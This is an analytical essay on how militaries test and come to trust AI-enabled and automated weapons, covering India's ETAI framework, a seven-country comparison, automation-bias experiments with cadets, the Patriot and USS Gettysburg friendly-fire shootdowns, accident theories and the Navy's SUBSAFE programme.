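None of India's ordinary trial stages was designed for software that learns. On 17 October 2024 the Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, and the head of DRDO, Samir Kamat, launched a framework called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI). The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024) and the law firm JSA list its five principles as reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The Defence AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency are supposed to guide and carry out military AI projects, according to Gowri (2025).

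The principles, such as reliability, are sensible, but they don't specify how many times to fly a drone in testing, in what weather, or how many misses to allow. JSA points out that the framework has no legal force and that the agencies involved coordinate poorly. India told the United Nations in 2025 that it "is developing" a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence, so the version it launched the year before was probably unfinished.

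If ETAI becomes an extra stage at the end of the approval process, it will slow approval and may add very little knowledge. It would be more useful if it replaced some of the existing checks on AI systems and required developers to hand over their test data. India hasn't published any case in which ETAI approved or stopped a weapon, so it's too early to say which will happen.

India's case therefore shows that a testing system can be slow without being informative, but not that slow systems are usually uninformative. The 20 misleading successes support this interpretation, but the Tapas trials count against it.

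### Seven countries compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the public record for the four countries in this section and for the United States, Ukraine and Russia, which were covered earlier.

| Country | Testing capacity | Independence | Speed | Known performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong, though smaller since 2025 | Strong | Slow approval of large weapons; seven months from contract to combat for one attack drone | Detailed for large weapons, sparse for small drones |
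| Ukraine | Very strong in combat feedback, limited in controlled trials | Weak | Approval in two weeks to three months | AI guidance reportedly raises the share of drones that arrive to 70–80% |
| Russia | Medium | Weak | Quick first use of small drones; formal approval of a ground robot that saw little use | Mostly footage that Russian sources chose |
| China | Unclear; its own specialists complain | Weak | Unknown | Unknown, with no recent combat |
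| Israel | Medium to strong | Weak | Wide use of Lavender approved about two weeks into a war | About 10% of people wrongly marked, by accounts the military disputes |
| Germany | Medium to strong | Medium: the buyer tests, but parliament controls the money | Ten months from trial contracts to approval of first orders; no mass-production order 19 months after the trial contracts | HX-2 hit rates from 36% to about 88%, depending on the place |
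| India | Medium | Medium: the services test, and an outside auditor reports | Years by the normal route, much quicker by the emergency one | No public hit rates for attack drones |

The table cannot separate the effect of weak independence on speed from the effect of war. Ukraine, Russia and Israel all have weak independence and all moved quickly, but all three were also at war, which would explain their speed just as well. The table contains no country with weak testing, no war and a known speed. China might have been that country if its approval times were public.

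The United States is also the only one of the seven countries with a strongly independent testing office. Comparing it with the other six therefore can't separate the effect of that office from the effect of anything else unusual about the United States, such as its budget. Approval times in those six range from weeks to years, so other causes must explain most of that difference.

Seven cases are too few to cover the possible combinations. Rating each country only as strong or weak on capacity, independence, authority and speed of feedback gives 16 types of testing institution, so at least nine would have no example, even before considering money, war or the kind of weapon. Statistical methods can't estimate the effect of a combination that nobody has observed.

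The choice of countries also biases the comparison. All seven are large military powers or at war, and most have journalists, auditors or foreign researchers who write about their weapons. The group leaves out Turkey, which has sold more armed drones than any other country in recent years, and Iran, whose attack drones Russia and the United States have both copied. The pattern could look different if either country tested carefully in secret and still fielded weapons quickly, or fielded bad weapons that nobody reported.

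The last column also partly measures how much each country lets the public know. Germany's drones look erratic partly because witnesses talked to newspapers and a Ukrainian evaluation became public, while China's appear to have no failures at all. A country with honest testers and a free press will appear to have worse weapons than one that hides its results.

The speed column also mixes different measures. Ukraine's figure is the time to approve a product, Israel's is the time to permit the use of existing software, and Germany's ends with a funding vote. None of them measures how long it took to get a working fleet. The systems also differ, since a list of names, a cheap drone and a surveillance aircraft that flies at 30,000 feet fail in different ways and need different tests.

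The seven cases also depend on one another. Ukrainian troops tried a German drone before Germany had finished testing it, India buys Israeli and American weapons that others have tested, and every army in the table has studied the war in Ukraine. A country with weak testing may field a good weapon because another country tested it.

Even seven cases can disprove a general claim. If the officers' account is right, Israel's approval of Lavender shows that measuring a system's error rate does not always lead a military to avoid the errors. India's purchases show that a long official procedure does not always delay first use, because the services can bypass it.

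## Does test evidence make soldiers use a system?

Most of the dates in the comparison of seven countries mark an approval or a purchase, and a drone can go unused after either. Schmidt and Guertin's "speed of trust" argument is about whether commanders then choose to rely on it. Researchers have tested only one part of that argument, which is whether people follow a machine's advice more often when told it has been thoroughly tested. Their experiments don't measure how long a military takes to adopt a system.

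### What a claim of testing does

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at each picture. They played five practice rounds and then ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after the participant answered, and the participant could then change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, whether the advice was right, and how they described the adviser. Some participants read that it had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", while others read that its testing and training were still going on.

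When the adviser was an AI, the claim that it had been extensively tested raised the share of rounds in which people changed their answer by about 1.7 percentage points. Across all kinds of adviser, people changed their answer in 23% of rounds. The advice matched a participant's first answer in about half the rounds, leaving nothing to change, so the effect when the AI disagreed was probably nearer three or four points, which is still small. Making the pictures harder had about twice the effect of the testing claim.

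The effect of test evidence varied between participants. People who scored below the median on a scale of general trust in AI hardly distinguished between an AI described as well tested and one that wasn't. Participants who got every practice picture right changed their answers in about 20% of rounds when the AI was well tested and 16% when it wasn't, while those who did badly in practice changed theirs at much the same rate either way. Test evidence seems to influence people more when they have their own judgement to weigh against it.

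In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Group | Changed answer, adviser "extensively tested" | Changed answer, adviser still in testing |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 8.5% | 4.6% |
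| Comparable civilians | 11.7% | 11.4% |

Cadets changed their minds 3.9 percentage points more often, give or take about two, when the adviser was described as well tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. Cadets read a randomly assigned description in each round, so the description itself must have caused the gap. This is the best direct evidence on how quickly trust forms, but even the well-tested adviser changed a cadet's mind only about once in twelve rounds. The paper's summary table gives overall rates about twice as high for both groups, so the ratios are more reliable than the levels.

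The contrast between cadets and civilians is weaker evidence because the groups differed in other ways. The civilians took part in 2022 and came from nine countries, and fewer of them were men. The cadets also got 77% of practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the civilians. Cadets who respond to test evidence may have learned to do so at West Point, or the academy may attract people who already do.

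Neither experiment varied who had done the testing. Participants didn't learn whether the tester was independent, how many trials there had been or how often the adviser had failed. The "extensively tested" adviser was also right no more often than the other one, because its accuracy was random too. The cadets were therefore responding to a claim that was unrelated to the quality of the advice. A manufacturer that tests its own drones can make the same claim, and it may persuade soldiers just as well until the drones perform badly. So the result supports the idea that soldiers care about testing, but it doesn't show that honest testing persuades them more than an unsupported claim.

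### How much trust is warranted

Trust is warranted when it matches how well a system works. Psychologists call relying on a machine too much automation bias, and it contributed to Patriot missile crews shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output even though it is more reliable than they are. A military with only algorithm aversion leaves good systems unused. If it has automation bias, it accepts bad systems, so its rapid adoption is not a success.

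The aircraft task is simple enough to work out what a soldier ought to do. Suppose the soldier alone is right with probability *p*, the machine is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they disagree about friend or foe, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the machine is:

a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

The numerator is the chance that the machine is right and the soldier wrong. The denominator adds the chance of the reverse.

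| Machine's accuracy | Chance the machine is right in a disagreement with a soldier who is 77% accurate | The same, with a soldier who is 52% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 48% |
| 77% | 50% | 76% |
| 90% | 73% | 89% |
| 95% | 85% | 95% |

A soldier should defer to a machine only if it is more accurate than the soldier. Judging this requires knowing the machine's accuracy in the present conditions and having a realistic estimate of one's own. Being told that a system was "extensively tested" provides neither. If fog cuts the machine's accuracy from 90% to 60% while the soldier's stays at 77%, the chance that the machine is right when the two disagree falls from 73% to 31%. A soldier who remembers only the 90% figure will then do worse with the machine than without it.

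In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, the AI's advice was right half the time, so the average cadet would have done best to ignore it. They report that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds and civilians in 9.0%, but only about half of those rounds contained wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, which are also the paper's adjusted estimates.

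By the paper's count, both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which suggests that the cadets' training had not reduced their algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four of every nine, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with advice. The paper analyses 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the advice, and to count keeping a right answer as a rejection.

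### What experience and training add

Soldiers get test results secondhand and also learn from their own flights, but a few flights can easily mislead them. If a drone works 90% of the time, 27% of crews will see at least one failure in their first three flights. Crews that stop using a drone after one failure, as some Ukrainian units can afford to do with cheap models, would often reject a good one. If a drone works only 60% of the time, about 22% of crews would see no failures in three flights. With published test results, a crew can see that one failure in three flights is not unusual for a good drone, and that three successes are weak evidence that a drone is reliable. Crews' own flights reveal problems that range tests missed, such as local jamming and the crew's own mistakes.

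An error by one drone can also lower pilots' trust in the rest of its group. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a small US Air Force study of this "pull-down effect". Lyons, one of the researchers, warned against relying on a single study of that size, and the team had not yet tested whether training reduces the effect.

A little training may increase overreliance on AI before further training reduces it. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their knowledge of AI and their experience with it. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest. People who know a little about AI apparently rely on it most, though these figures compare different people and don't follow anyone through a course. The US Army's new course on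 small attack drones lasts three weeks, while soldiers in Ukraine say that pilots of first-person-view drones need about three months to become even minimally effective, according to Steckler.

The longest argument about experience began with a survey, in 2014 and early 2015, of about 450 US personnel who direct air strikes from the ground. When troops were under fire, they preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones. The drones had remote pilots, so the survey measured attitudes to distance more than to autonomy. In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. They could not find the level of confidence at which people became willing to use drones.

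Jon Askonas and Colby Howard objected in War on the Rocks that the original article didn't say how many respondents had ever called in a strike from a drone. Macdonald and Schneider replied that they had asked. On average, 20% of the strikes respondents had directed came from drones. Having directed an armed drone in combat made no significant difference to their preference. Respondents who had more contact than average with drone crews were about twice as likely to prefer drones, or to have no preference, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. Respondents also passed the survey on to one another, so the sample may not represent the whole group.

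Experienced Predator and Reaper pilots wrote, also in War on the Rocks, that they couldn't reconcile the survey with the trust they had seen over hundreds of engagements. They had an interest in drones being trusted, and they mostly met controllers who had already accepted one. But they were describing what people did, which a survey can't measure.

Schneider and Macdonald had written of troops' distrust of drones that "building better drones will not solve this problem". Paul Scharre replied in CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) that troops would learn to trust them. Joint exercises might help if the distrust comes from unfamiliarity, but better test scores won't remove it if it comes from a feeling that a pilot in the cockpit shares the danger. The survey evidence slightly favours unfamiliarity, but it is thin.

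### What senior officers say they want

Officers who will decide how units use AI care about some of the things that tests measure. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated nine hypothetical AI systems in a large war. The systems' features varied at random, so the survey could estimate how much each feature changed trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

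| Change in the invented system | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| The most civilian deaths instead of the fewest | −0.31 |

The survey gave the officers a system's precision as a fact, whereas a real buyer has to learn it from a test and decide whether to believe the result. One officer wanted better than 95% accuracy from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. The survey's closest measure of whether independent testers matter is how much the officers valued international regulation, but rules about using a weapon aren't evidence that it works.

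Officers face no consequences for their survey answers, and Lushenko acknowledges that the survey doesn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Soldiers also work under orders and may have to use a system they distrust. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military's own procedures can direct people to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and no test of individual judgement would detect this. In combat, soldiers may also have to choose between a drone they doubt and no air support, so someone who ranks the drone second in a questionnaire may still call for it gladly.

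US Army researchers have tried to study trust in conditions closer to real use. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop exercise to live fire. At several of them, soldiers rated their trust before training, after training and after using the equipment. One event was almost exactly the experiment needed to test the speed-of-trust argument. Eighteen soldiers split into three groups, each using a bomb-dropping drone that succeeded at a different rate, but the event ended when all three drones broke. An armed four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users completed a round of practice.

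The researchers also concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, because when they checked which answers went together, one group of questions that seemed to be about trust moved in the wrong direction. If specialists who spent a month with the soldiers find trust this hard to measure, a commander's remark that the troops "trust" a new drone is very weak evidence that they do.

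### Two systems that users set aside

During the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler, who heard this from a defence official who works on AI, blames a lack of doctrine and training. The captain, rather than a testing office, delayed the software's first use on that ship, which fits the speed-of-trust argument. But this is a single second-hand anecdote, and Steckler doesn't report what test results the captain had seen. Better results might have persuaded the captain to install the update, or the captain might have waited anyway, since a crew whose current software is stopping missiles takes a serious risk by switching to something unfamiliar.

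The Shadow drone is better documented. It passed its operational test in 2002 as a reconnaissance aircraft, and infantry units valued it in that role. From 2014 the Army paired it with Apache attack helicopters. This kind of pairing had a good precedent. War on the Rocks reports that a task force in Iraq raised its mission success from 80% to as much as 95% in 2006 by combining drones with helicopters. Those figures come from the task force's commander, who counted a mission as successful if it killed the enemy with no American casualties.

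The Shadow was poorly suited to working with Apache helicopters. It took a long time to launch, and it couldn't fly in wind and rain that the Apaches could handle. Helicopter crews were already too busy to deal with its technical faults. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war, and one company commander explained that they had "more reliable and lethal" ways to watch the enemy. The Army still published papers supporting the pairing in 2024, and kept it until 2025.

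The crews were right to distrust the pairing, and more reassurance would only have put a bad combination into use. The Army lacked a way for the units' judgement to reach the people running the programme. Steckler, who served in one of these squadrons, says officers at that level had no good channel for raising concerns, and that the Army named the squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing. For about a decade, anyone counting deliveries would have recorded the Shadow as successfully fielded by Army aviation.

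## Accidents and failures of fielded systems

Crews who distrust a system can leave it behind, as some units did with the Shadow. But in the best-documented accidents with highly automated weapons, crews trusted equipment that was giving them false information. Investigators mostly blame training, command and the way crews used the weapon, and seldom list poor testing as a cause, although in two American cases testers or researchers had already found serious weaknesses.

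### How the Patriot went to war

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon with a human supervisor under the Pentagon's current definitions.

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American anti-missile system meant for the opening of a nuclear war, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. His team's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

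Ballistic missiles changed this, since they arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and some reported near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automation in air defence and urged the Army's system and training developers to be cautious, but he says he "got nowhere".

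Ten years later the Army tested a new version, PAC-3, with an interceptor that destroys a missile by hitting it. In developmental testing it missed only one of ten targets. Soldiers then used it in four operational tests between February and May 2002, and something went wrong in all four. *PAC-3 Production to Continue Despite Program Shortcomings* (Boese, 2002) reports that PAC-3 missiles destroyed two of the five targets assigned to them. If the true success rate was the same in both rounds, chance would produce a drop at least this large about one time in 13, so the results suggest but don't prove that the missile performed worse in operational testing.

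Each failure had a different cause. Lockheed Martin, which made the missile, told Flight International that 80% of the problems had nothing to do with the missile itself. One was a failed generator on a launcher. Such failures still matter, because a crew under attack needs both the generator and the missile to work.

DOT&E concluded that the Patriot had not met all of its key requirements. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran American missile defence, said that the faults were "not severe" and that the Army should keep fielding the system while fixing them, because it had no equivalent system. The Army postponed the full-rate production decision but went ahead with plans to buy 72 more missiles. It went on to make many more purchases without full-rate approval, much as the Air Force did with the Reaper.

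DOT&E's report on the test is dated October 2002. When the United States invaded Iraq five months later, the Army had received only slightly more than 50 of the new missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Claims PAC-3 Success Against Iraqi Missiles*.

### Two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights

The Patriot did its main job well in Iraq. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. DOT&E had predicted from the 2002 test that the system would handle simple missiles of this kind.

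On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Hawley's account of the second shootdown shows how a precaution can cause an accident. After the Tornado's loss, units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters had forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode, and ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. When they did, the first available launcher fired.

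An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had trained them to do. He was not neutral, because the accidents had proved him right, but he had written his warning 11 years earlier.

The Defense Science Board blamed three main shortfalls:

- The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by exchanging coded radio signals, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), performed very poorly.
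- Patriot batteries, AWACS radar planes and Aegis warships shared too little information, so a battery could be almost alone on the battlefield.
- The Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust its software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss also found that the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threats in Iraq. Training had also narrowed crews' skills. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft "have atrophied".

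None of these findings lists a lack of testing as a cause, and the first concerns a known fault. The IFF equipment had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had the resolve to fix it.

An operational test could hardly have revealed the shootdowns directly. There were two in about 41,000 flights, and at that rate a test would need about 47,000 friendly flights for a 90% chance of seeing one. But the causes of the shootdowns were far more common than the shootdowns themselves. An exercise with 100 flights has almost no chance of producing a shootdown, but it can easily show that the IFF equipment often fails or that crews don't question the computer.

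DOT&E therefore knew that the Patriot had serious problems but could not prevent the deaths. The test failures that became public involved missiles that did not launch or did not destroy a target, not the failures that killed the airmen. Keeping PAC-3 out of the war might not have saved anyone, because the older interceptor did most of the shooting and older Patriots also had an automatic mode. Exercises and Hawley's research provided more useful information, but nobody with the power to change the software, training or procedures acted on it in time.

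### Ten years of retests

The Army changed the Patriot's hardware, software and procedures after the war and ran a limited operational test of each major new software version. DOT&E found that the version tested between May 2012 and January 2013 performed better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others. This is a good reason to retest after upgrades, since a military that checked only the improvements would have missed the worse results.

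Training had changed less than the software. DOT&E judged the training inadequate to prepare operators for complex engagements, as it had in the two previous tests. Many of the test unit's experienced operators had also moved to units about to deploy, so inexperienced soldiers did much of the work.

By then the Army had dealt with 14 of DOT&E's 21 earlier recommendations. One of those still open was to test the Patriot in exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, sensors and weapons, roughly the conditions in which it had shot down the two aircraft a decade before. DOT&E couldn't make the Army follow its recommendations.

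### The USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

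The captain ordered the shots, so the weapon was not autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. But he was relying on Aegis, the computer system that combines a warship's radar, displays and weapons, and the ship had identified the jet it destroyed as a Houthi anti-ship missile. The IFF equipment and Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, might have corrected the mistake, but both had been unreliable for weeks. The sailors on watch didn't know the IFF wasn't working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

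U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, sailors on the cruiser who didn't challenge bad decisions forcefully enough, and poor cohesion across the strike group. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. One official said the earlier joint training had rushed through a list, leaving no time to try another approach when something failed.

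Investigators blamed the captain most, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and the Navy relieved him in January 2025. They also criticised people above him, including a watch officer on the strike group's staff who gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group from worn equipment and inexperienced crews.

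The Navy's summary does not list testing among the causes of the shootdown. Afterward, however, the Navy found that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and it spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. Either the fault escaped whatever checks the software went through before it reached the ships, or someone noticed it and did not fix it.

DOT&E had been warning about Aegis for years. In 2014 it asked the Navy to finish testing and reporting on each new version before the ships that carried it deployed. Its 2023 annual report said that testing was at risk of being inadequate because the programme had no approved master test plan. DOT&E approved one in September 2024, the month the *Truman* group's deployment began. *Aegis Modernization Program*, in DOT&E's annual report for that fiscal year, describes software stability problems in the displays and the main radar,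 and says there wasn't enough data to judge whether the current software series was effective in combat.

Three months after the shootdown, testers tried Aegis on the *Chosin*, a cruiser of the same class. DOT&E reported that they found performance problems in Aegis and in the network that lets ships share radar data, and that mechanical trouble aboard the ship cut the test short. One of the *Gettysburg*'s faults had been that its IFF data did not match data from that network.

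It is plausible but unproven that incomplete testing contributed to the shootdown. The Navy redacted much of the investigation, and DOT&E's public assessments don't name the *Gettysburg* or describe its IFF fault. Better testing would not have fixed the crew's other problems. But testers could warn a crew that its IFF is unreliable, and a crew that knows this may check by radio before firing.

### The South African gun accident

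On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along the line of guns beside it, killing nine South African soldiers and injuring 14. Because the gun could aim under computer control, journalists at first suspected a software fault, and writers on autonomous weapons still sometimes cite the accident as a case of a robot killing its own side.

The official inquiry, whose conclusions the defence minister announced in January 2008, blamed a mechanical failure in which a small pin sheared. If that is right, the accident provides little evidence about software. It is closer to an ordinary failure of design, manufacture or inspection, which a military could look for by examining the part or running the gun until something broke. A short operational test might have missed it, since a part can work for years before it wears out.

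| Accident | Deaths | What official findings blamed | Earlier evidence of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | 3 | Poor IFF, little shared information, largely automatic operation, crews trained to trust it | IFF failures in exercises; Hawley's 1992 warning |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | 0 | The captain's decision, little joint training, weak backup and cohesion | Unstable Aegis software and too little test data |
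| Lohatla, 2007 | 9 | A mechanical failure in the gun | None made public |

Official findings may understate how much inadequate testing contributed to an accident. Inquiries usually start with the people on duty, whose decisions are recent and easy to reconstruct. It is harder to connect a particular death to a decision ten years earlier to skip an exercise or leave a recommendation unaddressed. The inquiry also normally reports to the service that bought the weapon, and that service can correct one officer's mistake more cheaply than a fault in every ship.

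### Weapons that failed to perform

Some weapons don't work when troops need them, though they harm nobody on their own side. The Switchblade 300, a small American attack drone that a soldier launches from a tube, had been used in combat in Afghanistan since 2012. The United States sent hundreds to Ukraine from the spring of 2022. Ukrainian troops found that Russian jamming interfered with the drones and that the warhead was too small for most vehicles.

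The Switchblade's combat record came from a war in which the enemy had hardly any jammers. A few flights against a strong jammer on an American range would probably have exposed its weakness to jamming before 2022. Countries that buy a weapon because of another army's combat record risk missing similar weaknesses.

In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and another ran into its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported the following month. In another test a few weeks earlier, a different drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water, but was rescued and declined medical care. Reuters attributed the incidents to human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from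 other companies.

These mishaps partly show the value of testing. The Navy learned about the faults in trials off its own coast, and the Pentagon's innovation unit paused a contract of nearly $20 million with one of the software suppliers. A military without such trials might have discovered the same faults in its first battle and could easily have blamed them on the enemy. But the Navy had already committed more than $160 million to one of the boat makers, which was building dozens of boats a month. As with low-rate production of larger weapons, the Navy was buying boats while still finding out whether they worked.

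A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 has become part of the debate about AI targeting. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). No published finding links the strike to an AI system's output or to a failure of testing, so it isn't evidence for either side of the argument about testing institutions.

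### Are such accidents inevitable?

Two schools of thought about organisations disagree on how far careful institutions can prevent accidents like these. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the more pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that a system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will sometimes have a serious accident, however good its staff are. Interactive complexity means that the system's parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can see at the time. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. Extra safety devices can make things worse, because they add parts that interact.

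The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown fits this theory closely. Commanders had added a standby setting as a precaution, but with the Patriot in automatic mode and a false track on its radar, an order to get ready caused it to fire. Tests of the Patriot as designed would not have covered this combination, because commanders invented the standby procedure during the war.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, took a more optimistic view. They studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers. These high-reliability organisations put safety ahead of other goals, had backups for people as well as equipment, trained constantly, let junior staff stop an operation, and looked for small errors and learned from them. On this account, testing is one way an organisation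 learns.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared high-reliability theory with normal accidents theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The United States had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, which seems to favour the high-reliability school, but Sagan found a long series of near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, for example, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba towards Florida. The operators were running a test tape that simulated an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for a real launch.

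Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow better. He added that organisations often hide or reinterpret their errors for political reasons, to protect themselves, so they learn less from accidents than the high-reliability school expects. The record can still be read the other way, since none of the near misses became a catastrophe. That was probably partly good design and partly luck, which are hard to separate using archives.

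Aircraft carriers were one of the Berkeley group's main examples, yet in a single deployment the *Truman* and its escorts lost three F/A-18s and the carrier hit a merchant ship. A high-reliability theorist would reply that the strike group had stopped behaving like a high-reliability organisation, because it had trained together too little, its crews were short of people, and junior sailors had not spoken up. That is a fair reading of the findings, but it shows a weakness in the theory, since no accident can count against it if every accident is taken as proof that the right habits had lapsed.

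Lapses are dangerous partly because the failure rates of independent safeguards multiply. Suppose a ship has two ways to recognise a friendly jet, each of which fails 2% of the time, independently of the other. Both fail together once in 2,500 times. If wear and software faults raise each failure rate to 20%, both fail once in 25 times, which is 100 times as often. A crew that doesn't know about the change will keep behaving as though the risk were 1 in 2,500. Regular testing of equipment in service can reveal the change, even if it cannot prevent every unexpected interaction.

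### SUBSAFE, a strict regime that worked

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is a good example of strict certification. The Navy created it in 1963, after the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive on 10 April, killing all 129 people aboard. The programme is meant to ensure that a submarine's hull keeps water out and that the boat can surface if some gets in. Its rules cover design, materials, welding, testing and repairs, and they require physical evidence, such as a test record, that every critical part meets the standard. A boat needs certification to operate without restrictions, and the people who check compliance don't work for the programme manager.

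Between 1915 and 1963 the U.S. Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard and did not have SUBSAFE safety certification. The Navy had put off the full certification work to get the boat back to sea sooner. The cause of the sinking is still disputed, so certification might not have saved it.

The earlier losses include primitive submarines, so the old rate of one every three years is a poor baseline for modern submarines. But even if the Navy would otherwise have lost only one a decade, the chance of losing none in 60 years would be about 1 in 400. Better technology and training probably contributed, but certification very likely did too.

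SUBSAFE has the authority to keep a vessel from normal service, which DOT&E lacks. In the same navy, a submarine with an unverified weld can't dive freely, but the cruiser *Gettysburg* could go to war with combat software that DOT&E lacked the data to judge.

Copying SUBSAFE for autonomous weapons would be difficult. It protects against water pressure, which doesn't adapt as an enemy does, and a hull can go years without an important modification, while attack drones may need new software every week. The programme is also narrow in scope and doesn't claim to prevent collisions or bad navigation. The certified submarine *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain in 2005, and one sailor died, but the boat surfaced and made it back to port. A similar approach to drones might certify only a few functions that rarely change, such as the arming switch and the limits on where a drone may attack, and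 let the rest of the software change quickly.

### Why accident counts can't rank countries

If weak testing makes weapons less safe, militaries with weak testing institutions should have more accidents. Public data are not enough to check this, because a fair comparison needs both the number of accidents and a measure of use, such as flight hours, and few countries publish either for drones.

The United States publishes more accident data than most countries. Air Force figures that Bloomberg reported in 2012 gave its large drones, the Global Hawk, Predator and Reaper, 9.31 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.03 for the whole fleet. The gap doesn't show how well the drones were tested, because pilots of crewed aircraft can feel a vibration or see ice on a wing, and commanders will send drones into weather they wouldn't send a crew into.

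Accident rates are unstable when they are based on few crashes. A force that flies 5,000 hours and has one crash has a rate of 20 per 100,000 hours, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 111. Few countries have flown a single type of armed drone for long enough to narrow that range much.

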